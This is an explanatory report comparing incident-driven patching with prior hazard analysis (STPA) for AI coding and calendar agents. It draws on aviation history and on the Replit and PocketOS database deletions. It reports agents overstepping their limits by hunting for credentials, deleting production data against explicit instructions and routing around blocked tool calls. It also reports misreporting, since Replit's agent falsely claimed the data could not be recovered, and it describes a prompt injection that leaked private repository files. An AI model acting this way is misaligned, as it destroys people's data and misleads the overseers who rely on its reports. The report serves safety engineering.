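# Incident-driven patching and prior hazard analysis for deployed AI agents

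## AI agents, guardrails, incidents and hazards

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer bookings and analyse business data, and an agent with enough access to do useful work on a real system can also damage it. Teams that run agents can limit the damage in two broad ways. Incident-driven patching means waiting for a failure and then adding a check that stops it from recurring. Prior hazard analysis means searching in advance for ways the system could cause harm and designing against them. A team can do both but has limited time to divide between them, and engineers have argued about the balance since the 1940s, at first over aircraft and missiles.

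### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so something else can always intervene between the request and the action.

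Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a failing test suite pass, and the project folder holds a configuration file with a database password in it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a harmless version of this task, in which the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports success. Suppose instead that the tests fail because a database table is out of date. After the error is added to the prompt, the model outputs a plan to rebuild the table and a command that prints the configuration file. The harness runs the command and adds the password to the prompt. The model then outputs a command that logs in, drops the old table and creates a new one. The command returns a success message, the agent reruns the tests, and they pass. The developer has what they wanted if the password opened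 a scratch database, but if it opened the production database that serves customers, the customers' records are gone. The text in the loop may look the same in both cases.

The story is invented, but engineers have seen both parts of it happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one logged incident, an agent hit a login error and searched through configuration files for other credentials. Agents also tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

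### Where guardrails sit

A guardrail is any check or limit outside the model's own judgement that blocks, changes or escalates an agent's action. Many teams also use the word for instructions in the prompt, such as "never touch the production database". These aren't guardrails in this sense, because they work only if the model follows them. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Instructions can also be lost when a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces older messages with a summary, which Anthropic warns may omit specific instructions from early in the session.

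Classifiers are separate models that read what goes into the agent or what comes out. Claude Code's auto mode uses both kinds. On the input side, a probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection) and adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning is only text, so the model can disregard it. On the output side, a classifier examines the riskier tool calls before they run and can refuse them, and the model cannot ignore a refusal. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from this classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow a call. The classifier still missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, while blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The sample of 52 is small, but when the classifier missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger and then taken something the user had said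 as broader consent than it was. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, that safeguards built on models make harm less likely but do not guarantee safety.

A team can also require the model to write out a plan, which a person or a program must approve before any step runs. People seem to read these plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of the requests to run a single command. But the model can still depart from an approved plan, because it decides what to do next after every result. In the database example, most reviewers would have approved the plan "Find out why the tests fail and fix it".

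Some guardrails check a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness first runs hooks, which are small programs the developer supplies, and then applies rules that deny the call or send it to a person. Deny rules hold in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. The model cannot ignore these checks, but it may well find a way around them. When a call is blocked, Claude receives a rejection message and typically tries something else. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that built-in file tools and shell commands can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, a rule that matches a table-dropping command in the shell can let through a script that sends the same statement.

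When a person has to approve an agent's actions, the main weakness is that person's attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89%. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers worked in a purpose-built environment where they had little of their own to lose, so developers guarding real systems may do better. These limitations do less to explain why testers caught fewer commands after answering many prompts.

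Limits on an agent's permissions are a layer beneath these other safeguards. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate when an agent must ask from what it can touch. They assign the latter to boundaries that the operating system enforces and that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A read-only database account is the same type of boundary. If the configuration file had contained such an account, the command to drop the table would have failed whatever the model wrote. However, a boundary may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex's sandbox, for instance, confines only its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

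### Incidents, near misses, losses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm to a real party. A near miss is an event in which an agent could have caused harm, but luck or a safeguard prevented it. Companies use these terms more loosely. For example, Anthropic's list of "incidents" that auto mode prevented includes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. This was a near miss because auto mode's classifier stopped the agent.

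The other two terms come from safety engineering. In their handbook on the System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, leaked information or a failed mission. They define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In their example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from people and nobody is hurt. They exclude states that a system must be in to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight, even though it could crash. By that test, an agent's access to a database is not a hazard if its work requires that access, but its ability to destroy production data without anyone's authorisation is.

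Suppose the team in the earlier example put the production password into the configuration file in January. Until June, the developers ask only for page layouts and bug fixes, no test depends on the state of a table, and the agent never opens the file. In June a test does depend on a table's state, and the agent uses the password to rebuild the table in production. The hazard had existed since January, but a team that judged safety by counting incidents would have found no problem until June.

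### Patching and prior analysis

Incident-driven patching adds safeguards after a failure. If an agent drops a database table, for example, the team finds the command in the log and writes a rule that blocks such commands or sends them to a person for approval. A thorough team also changes the password involved, checks other projects for the same mistake, and keeps the case as a test. Near misses can prompt the same work with less harm. This approach gives the team concrete evidence that the failure was possible, and the team does no work on dangers that never materialise.

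In a prior hazard analysis, done in January before the agent runs, the team lists the losses it cannot accept, such as destroyed customer data. It then works back to the system states that would allow those losses and asks how each state could arise. STPA looks for causes in the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system, while Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each part can fail. Either method could find the password in the configuration file, though neither is certain to. Prior hazard analysis differs from incident-driven patching more in timing than in rigour, because structured methods also exist for investigating accidents, such as CAST, which Leveson and Thomas pair with STPA.

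### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

*The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, describes how aircraft designers relied on patching before the 1940s. They dealt with the obvious hazards, flew the aircraft until a problem appeared or it crashed, then corrected the problem and flew again. This practice, called fly-fix-fly, worked best with low, slow aircraft, and losses grew as performance improved. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, in accidents that killed 8,547 people. Investigators mostly blamed the pilots. Some engineers disagreed, and the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces their position to two 1946 papers, by Amos Wood and William Stieglitz. Stieglitz wanted manufacturers to treat a safety group as just as important as the stress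 or aerodynamics groups.

Ballistic missiles convinced the military that fixing faults after accidents was not enough, because there were no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during operational testing. In one silo, the designers had chosen the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile, without considering that the crew would have to lower it, still full, after a test. The first time a crew did this, the missile fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. There had been no earlier incident to learn from. The modifications that investigators found necessary would have cost so much that the military retired the whole system. Leveson grants that fly-fix-fly had reduced repeat accidents with identical causes, but she objects that letting each accident happen once was too expensive and, with nuclear weapons,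 unacceptable.

The Air Force published its first system safety specification, for missiles, in 1962. In 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, which covered all the services. Under the standard, contractors identify hazards and rank them by severity and, since a 1977 revision, by probability. They then eliminate the hazards or reduce the risk to a level that a responsible authority accepts. The current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes the standard as a requirement across the US armed forces.

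The handbook's best examples are hazards that engineers caught before they caused an accident. One engineer noticed that in the PAVE LOW helicopter, a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. He checked two other aircraft types that used the same system, and the Air Force barred all of them from certain low-level missions until it had made corrections. Statistics are harder to find. The Navy's F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, which had one. The Air Force Safety Agency declines to call this proof because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating environment.

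Commercial aviation kept fly-fix-fly, alongside hazard analysis and strict regulation. Leveson thinks it works there because airliner designs change slowly, so past accidents remain a good guide. When manufacturers introduced new technology, such as computerised flight controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots made different kinds of errors. The risk analysis for a 1999 Titan IV rocket launch covered only problems from previous launches. It rated the generation of software constants as low risk because that process had never caused trouble, but the process contributed to the loss of an $800 million satellite.

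### Why agents reopen the question

If Leveson is right, patching is worthwhile when a system changes little from year to year. Agents meet that condition poorly, partly because the same agent can behave differently on the same task, since the harness samples the model's output from a range of likely continuations. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe this as giving up predictability to gain flexibility. An engineer who adds a guardrail, replays the failed task and sees no failure may have fixed the problem or may just have been lucky. The same uncertainty applies to tests before deployment.

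Companies also replace the model an agent runs on. In March 2026 Anthropic was documenting overeager behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, and by August it was reporting tests on Opus 5, with Opus 4.7 in between. OpenAI bundles model-specific instructions with Codex, so changing the model can also change the prompt. A classifier tuned to one model's behaviour, or an analysis that assumed that behaviour, may fit the next model badly, whereas a read-only database account prevents writes whichever model is used.

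The list of possible actions also keeps growing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, makes new tools easy to add, and Doshi and colleagues warn that these tools can interact in ways that are hard to anticipate. They cite a case on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which planted instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and publish them in a public one. Reading and publishing files are both ordinary actions for a coding agent. An MCP server can even change the tools it offers during a session, as Bolin notes, so a team's analysis can be out of date within hours.

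This undermines prior analysis as well as patching. Patching also suits agents better than missiles, because a software team can send a new guardrail to every copy of an agent without recalling anything, and a failed run usually leaves a record of every call and result. Few studies directly compare the two approaches on language-model agents, so much of the argument still rests on theory and on experience with aircraft, missiles and chemical plants.

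## The case for fixing failures as they appear

### Why a team might wait for failures

Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on the organisation it works in. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, a paper from Google and Seoul National University, give the example of coworkers sharing information. Sharing is fine for routine coordination, but it may be wrong to share a client's insurance details with someone who has no clear need for them. No vendor can specify in advance what every customer will find acceptable, and a customer may not know until somebody objects. Kim and colleagues argue that a guardrail fixed before deployment will be too loose against new risks and too strict about legitimate local work. They propose that guardrails learn from the failures users report, and they built a system that automatically writes rules from those reports. They acknowledge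 that users report few failures, that some reports are mistaken, and that a rule drawn too broadly from a handful of cases can block useful work or let something harmful through.

This argument works better for privacy and office rules than for destructive actions. Almost no company wants an agent to delete its customer database, so a team can write a rule against that on the first day. It is harder to list local facts, such as which of several databases is live and which forgotten password opens it.

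Even when a team knows which losses it wants to prevent, it can imagine many ways they could happen and has little evidence for ranking them. A real failure shows that one of them is possible. In April 2026, an agent deleted a database belonging to a customer of Railway, a cloud hosting company. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes the event as one of the data points the company was using to decide what to make safer next.

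Patching is also fast, and a developer can put a new rule in force within hours. Its supporters contrast this with a structured analysis, which needs people who understand the whole system and may take them weeks. Until it is finished, the agent either sits idle or runs without the protections the analysis will recommend. This comparison somewhat overstates patching's advantage, because it counts time only from the failure and ignores how long the hazard existed before then.

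OpenAI has made the best-known argument for learning from early releases, which it calls iterative deployment. In the company's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the best way to handle the problems of deployment was a tight loop of learning from real use and adjusting carefully. He also argued that releasing gradually stronger systems would give people and institutions time to adapt. In *Our approach to AI safety*, from the same year, OpenAI added that even extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. Applied to agents, the argument is that developers can learn what they need to know from an agent that wipes a hobby project today before they connect a stronger one to hospital records. This works only if early failures do little harm and the lessons carry over to settings where failure would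 do serious harm. Altman accepted that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and wrote that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit's platform lets people with no programming experience build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app there. According to SaaStr, the development and live versions of the app shared a database, and nobody at SaaStr had realised this or that Replit's agent could write to it directly.

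Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters to make no changes. Around 18 July, after some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover them because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that Replit's rollback feature had worked. He went back to building the app that day. On 20 July he complained publicly that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such platforms, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

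Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within 72 hours of the incident he had announced a set of changes, the most important of which was to give every app separate databases for development and live data. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs, dates the launch to 21 July, initially as a beta for new apps, and says Replit would move existing apps over automatically. By 29 July Replit was also describing a fuller rollback system, an agent that consulted Replit's documentation before answering, and plans for a mode that let users discuss a project without the agent changing it. Three days is very little time to build separate databases for a whole platform, so Replit's engineers had probably started the work before the deletion.

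Even so, the case supports the argument that failures help a company set priorities. Two months earlier, on 16 May, Replit had published a release devoted to safety and security. It added scans for common security flaws, previews of earlier versions of an app, and an easier way to have the agent set up a database. The listed features did not include separating development data from live data. An analyst working backwards from a possible loss of customer data would probably have identified the shared database as a hazard quite quickly, but that is easy to say in hindsight.

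The case also fits OpenAI's argument fairly well. Lemkin was experimenting, he got his data back within about a day, and the incident led Replit to make databases safer for many other customers, or at least to do so sooner.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

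The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found an API token, a key that lets programs send commands to Railway, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

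On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the list does show a gap in one of the rules. That rule forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and its wording did not cover the web request that the agent used to delete the volume.

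Abdelwahab's account differs from Crane's on data recovery and tokens. He reports that Railway later recovered all of the data. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and he says the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create narrower ones, but concedes that Railway's design made the broadest the easiest to choose. Railway's *Public API* documentation partly supports both men. A customer can restrict a token to one workspace, or to one environment such as staging, but the dashboard offers no token restricted to one kind of operation. Restricting the token to staging would have protected PocketOS's database, but a token created to manage domains in production could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

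Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could undo a mistake, but the API deleted them immediately. Within days of Crane's post, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay and also postponed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the delay on 1 May, a week after the incident, and cited the agent's deletion as the reason.

### Narrow and structural fixes

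A narrow fix blocks one command or one route to a loss, while a structural fix removes the agent's power to cause the loss. A team can tell them apart by asking whether the same agent, with the same credentials, could do the same damage another way. If Replit had only blocked the command for deleting a table, its agent could still have overwritten every row. Once the live data was in a database that the agent could not write to, neither command could damage that data.

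Replit's separation is therefore structural, though it has gaps. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data only from a copy. But when a user publishes an app, Replit copies any changes the agent made to the development database's structure into the production database. If the agent has dropped a column in development, publishing can destroy live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user's attention. Some older apps also went without the separation for a long time. Under Replit's previous system, a copied app shared the original's database, and the published versions of both apps used it too. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

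The other measures from July 2025 do less. The planning mode protects a project only while the user stays in it, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. Access to Replit's documentation may stop the agent from giving false advice about recovery, but it changes only the model's input, so it isn't a guardrail.

Railway's 48-hour delay is harder to classify. It applies to every caller of the API, whatever the model outputs, so it removes the power to destroy a volume instantly, but it leaves the token's other powers intact. Railway's API also lets callers reset database passwords, so an agent with an account-wide token might be able to log in to a database and empty it without deleting the volume. The delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a team that went home on Friday afternoon could have come back on Monday after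 the 48 hours had passed. Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for that one API call but too strong for agents that hold broad tokens.

Crane had asked Railway to go further by requiring a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, letting customers restrict tokens by operation, and storing backups away from the data they protect. Railway made deletions reversible instead of adding a confirmation step, a practical choice because customers' automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out commands without waiting for a person.

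Railway uses a stronger control for its own built-in agent, which holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. In May 2026 a customer reported that the agent had deleted a production database volume (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the deletion was only a proposal, which the conversation showed as discarded. But another customer reported that the same agent had deleted a database and its disk after he asked it to look into a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). Nobody from Railway answered in that thread, so it is unclear whether the review step failed or the customer approved the change.

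An incident can prompt a structural fix as easily as a narrow one if the company asks what gave the agent the power to do the damage. Critics of patching often have narrow fixes in mind, such as a rule against the exact command that caused the last accident. Replit and Railway both went further within days.

### A similar loss nine months later

In both deletions, the agent was doing development work but had access to live data without the owner's knowledge, and written instructions failed to stop it. Masad had written that such a deletion should never be possible, and in April Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". These similarities could give the impression that the fixes of July 2025 had achieved little.

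Defenders of patching can answer that Replit's fix was never meant to reach other companies. Replit had no control over Cursor, Railway's API or the token on a PocketOS machine, so what happened to PocketOS is no evidence that the fix failed for Replit's own customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when agents interact across companies, some failures lie beyond any single organisation's controls. PocketOS was using only one agent, but responsibility was divided in a similar way. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the harness, Railway the API, and PocketOS the file containing the token. Replit, by contrast, provided both the agent and the database, so it could separate development from live data for all its customers by default.

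This is a good defence of Replit, but a weaker defence of patching as a way for an industry to learn. If every company fixes only the failures it has suffered, each can expect a first loss, which was Leveson's complaint about fly-fix-fly. Railway did not need to wait for its own loss, because the Replit deletion had been in the news since July 2025, and anyone at Railway could have asked whether an agent might destroy a customer's database with one command. The answer was easy to find, since the company had already built the 48-hour safeguard into its dashboard. Asking that question would have been a small piece of prior analysis, prompted by another company's incident.

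The stakes had also risen in those nine months. Lemkin lost about a day on an experiment, while Crane's customers had people waiting at the counter. A vendor that releases an agent early cannot keep the stakes low by itself, because its customers decide what to connect the agent to. By the summer of 2026, even testing before release had become risky for outsiders. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

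Railway had also received a much closer warning on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when a customer trying to repair a database deleted the wrong volume through the same API call and lost production data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's post, asked whether Railway could restore the data and did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, accurately, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway changed the API only after Crane's post had spread across social media, although the hazard was the same whether a person or an agent sent the command.

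## Analysing commands and feedback before deployment: STPA

STPA is a procedure for working out when each command in a system would do harm. Railway could have used it to examine volume deletion. Safety engineers use STPA mainly on aircraft and other systems that can kill people, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found in *From Silos to Systems* that its steps needed only a few adaptations for AI. They tried it on a medical prediction model, a reinforcement-learning system and an image generator, none of which was an agent.

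### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts divide a system into parts, work out how each part might fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way in the system as they do alone and don't affect each other through feedback loops. Those assumptions were accurate enough for electromechanical equipment. But Leveson and Thomas argue that in systems that depend on software, accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified.

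One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries were working properly.

The Mars Polar Lander was a costlier failure. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. They were also expected to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The programmers had started the landing routine early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

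Leveson concludes that safety is a problem of control. Accidents happen when the system doesn't adequately keep its behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is one of several possible reasons for that. The PocketOS deletion fits this account well. The token had the permissions Railway had given it and the API deleted the volume as documented, but nothing constrained the agent when it made a bad choice.

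A missing requirement can fairly be called a fault in the software, but an engineer who tests each part against its specification won't find it, because the specification omits that requirement.

Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits the calendar. Its tools list all events with their details (`list_events`), change an event (`update_event`) and send an email (`send_email`). The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools worked. Whether the model failed is less clear, since people often explain why they are moving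 a meeting.

### Losses and hazards

STPA's first step is to decide which outcomes to prevent. Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and ask what each values. They then define a loss for each value. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and the other people invited to a meeting value timely updates, so a late update is also a loss.

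This can produce a long list. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied the same method, with a language model's help, to an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses, and 145 losses. Somebody then has to decide which losses deserve attention, and Doshi and colleagues make this an explicit part of the process.

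For the calendar agent, the analysis produces two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The agent must also promptly tell all the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

Doshi and colleagues go directly from losses to these requirements, without drawing a control structure or tabulating unsafe control actions. This report adds the hazards, tables and loss scenarios below, following Leveson and Thomas's handbook to extend the calendar example.

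Two hazards are enough for the example:

- **H-1:** The system makes private details of an event available to someone who is not entitled to see them.
- **H-2:** An attendee has a different time for a meeting from the one in the calendar.

If Bob deletes the email unread, H-1 has occurred without a loss. STPA keeps hazards separate from losses because the team that builds the agent can control what the system sends Bob but not what he reads. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the system must not make private details available to people who aren't entitled to them". Following the handbook, they also write constraints for limiting the damage if the hazard occurs anyway. Here, the system might have to tell the user at once who received the details.

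Preventing one hazard can cause the other. An agent that never sent email could not leak anything to Bob that way, but it would cause H-2 every time it moved a meeting.

### The control structure

The second step is to draw the system as a set of control loops. A controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions to control something. Its commands are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback. It uses the feedback to form a process model, its internal picture of the state of what it controls. Thomas (2024), the handbook's co-author, describes the Mars lander in these terms. The feedback indicated a touchdown, so the computer's process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground. The computer then switched off the thrusters, a control action that would have been correct if the spacecraft had landed.

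In the diagram, controllers with more authority go above those with less, command arrows point down, and feedback arrows point up. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it. The calendar agent's control structure is small enough to fit in a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Edits the calendar, answers the agent's questions | The agent's questions and reports |
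| Agent | Calendar | `update_event` | Event details from `list_events` |
| Agent | What attendees know about the meeting | `send_email` | None from the attendees |

An analyst can inspect the part of an agent's process model that is written in the prompt: the events, the user's answers and the results of earlier calls. It is much harder to observe how the language model interprets that text.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can make flaws obvious, and it does here. Doshi and colleagues imagine the agent negotiating with attendees by email, but none of its three tools can read a reply. If Bob writes back that he can't make 3 p.m., the agent never receives the message. The user also has little control over what the agent sends. He approved the new time, but nothing in the example shows him the email before it goes out.

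### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For `send_email`, the answers might look like this.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
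|---|---|---|
| Not provided | **UCA-1:** The agent does not email an attendee when it has moved that person's meeting | H-2 |
| Provided | **UCA-2:** The agent emails private details of an event when the recipient is not entitled to see them | H-1 |
| Provided | **UCA-3:** The agent emails a new time when the calendar still has the old one | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-4:** The agent emails a new time before the user has agreed to the move | H-2 |
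| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-5:** The agent emails the new time after the original start of the meeting | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | **UCA-6:** The agent stops notifying attendees before it has emailed all of them | H-2 |

Each entry lists the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is the most important part, because nobody would build in a command that was always unsafe. It has to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes about them. For example, "when the recipient is not entitled to see the details" is a valid context. "When the agent treats the details as harmless" describes a belief that could cause the unsafe command, so it belongs in the fourth step.

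The last row takes some interpretation, because a single email has no duration and Leveson and Thomas treat this category as not applicable to one-off commands. But an agent that has to notify five people makes five calls, and it can stop after three. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a tutorial from MIT and Google (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), treats software rollbacks similarly. A rollback reaches 1% of a service first, then 10%, then all of it, so an engineer who stops too soon leaves part of the service running the faulty version.

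An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard fails. For example, if the user had to approve every email, UCA-2 would stay in the table, since the user might approve one without reading it.

A team that learned only from the leak to Bob would probably write a rule against UCA-2. Nothing about the leak points to the other five entries, all of which could occur without the agent revealing anything private. The team can also use those entries to spot bad fixes for UCA-2. For example, blocking all email would stop the leak but guarantee UCA-1.

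Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. That claim applies only to the ways a command can go wrong, and the analyst still has to think of the contexts. They could fill in the "provided" rows with wrong addresses and wrong times and never consider that an email about one event might mention another.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step asks why an unsafe control action might happen, and also how a perfectly good command could still end in a hazard. Thomas and colleagues sort the answers into four classes:

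1. The controller acts wrongly although its feedback is correct.
2. The feedback fails to show the true state.
3. The command never reaches the process.
4. The process receives the command and doesn't respond as it should.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives two reasons for a formal structure: beginners can get stuck at this step, and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

Here are two scenarios for the calendar agent.

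In **Scenario 1**, inadequate feedback leads to UCA-2. The user adds the medical appointment. The agent calls `list_events`, which returns the appointment and the meeting with Bob but doesn't indicate that Bob is allowed to see only the meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob, giving the appointment as the reason.

**Scenario 2: a correct command that never arrives.** The agent moves a meeting with three attendees and promptly emails each of them the right time. One address is out of date, so the message bounces. The agent has no tool for reading bounced mail, so it reports success, and the third attendee turns up at noon, the old time.

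The scenarios need different remedies. For the first, the team could have the calendar mark who may see each event, or hide unrelated events while the agent writes. For the second, the team needs a tool that reports delivery failures, and no rule about the content of emails would help. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes separately, because that hides how they combine. In the second scenario, the outdated address does harm only because the agent gets no feedback about it.

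Suppose instead that the calendar marks the appointment as private and the agent reveals it anyway. The feedback is correct, so this scenario belongs in the first class. Better labels alone won't prevent it, so something outside the model has to check the email before it goes out.

### Turning requirements into rules

Doshi and colleagues reach the same point by their shorter method. A model may interpret a requirement such as "only essential details" in different ways, and a program can't verify it. They therefore rewrite each of their two requirements as a specification that a program can check at every tool call.

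The privacy requirement becomes a data-flow rule. All details of an event are private from anyone not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private, and the user can explicitly confirm the labels. Each call to `send_email` must leave out anything that is private from the recipient. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the email to him can't include its details or anything derived from them. A classifier that screened outgoing mail would have to infer from the title that the appointment is embarrassing, but the rule works without that judgement. However, it also blocks harmless explanations, such as telling Bob that the meeting clashes with a budget review he wasn't invited to.

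It may stop far more than that if applied strictly. The model reads the whole calendar before it writes to Bob, so even "noon no longer works" derives partly from the private appointment. Some researchers try to track only the inputs that influenced a given output, but Doshi and colleagues point out that this inference is unreliable. They suggest masking unrelated calendar events before the agent writes the email. They also mention a more conservative policy that blocks `send_email` after any call to `list_events`. Since the agent presumably has to list events to find a conflict, this policy would block nearly every notification and cause H-2.

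The rule also has a gap. It restricts what goes into `send_email`, but the agent could use `update_event` to write the reason for the move into the description of Bob's meeting, where Bob would see it on most shared calendars. An analyst who had filled in a table of unsafe control actions for `update_event` would have had a good chance of noticing this. A rule from prior analysis can be as narrow as a patch if the analyst looks at only one command.

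The second requirement becomes an ordering rule: one `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each call to `update_event`. As worded, the rule covers failed calls too, so it could require the agent to announce a change that never happened, which is UCA-3.

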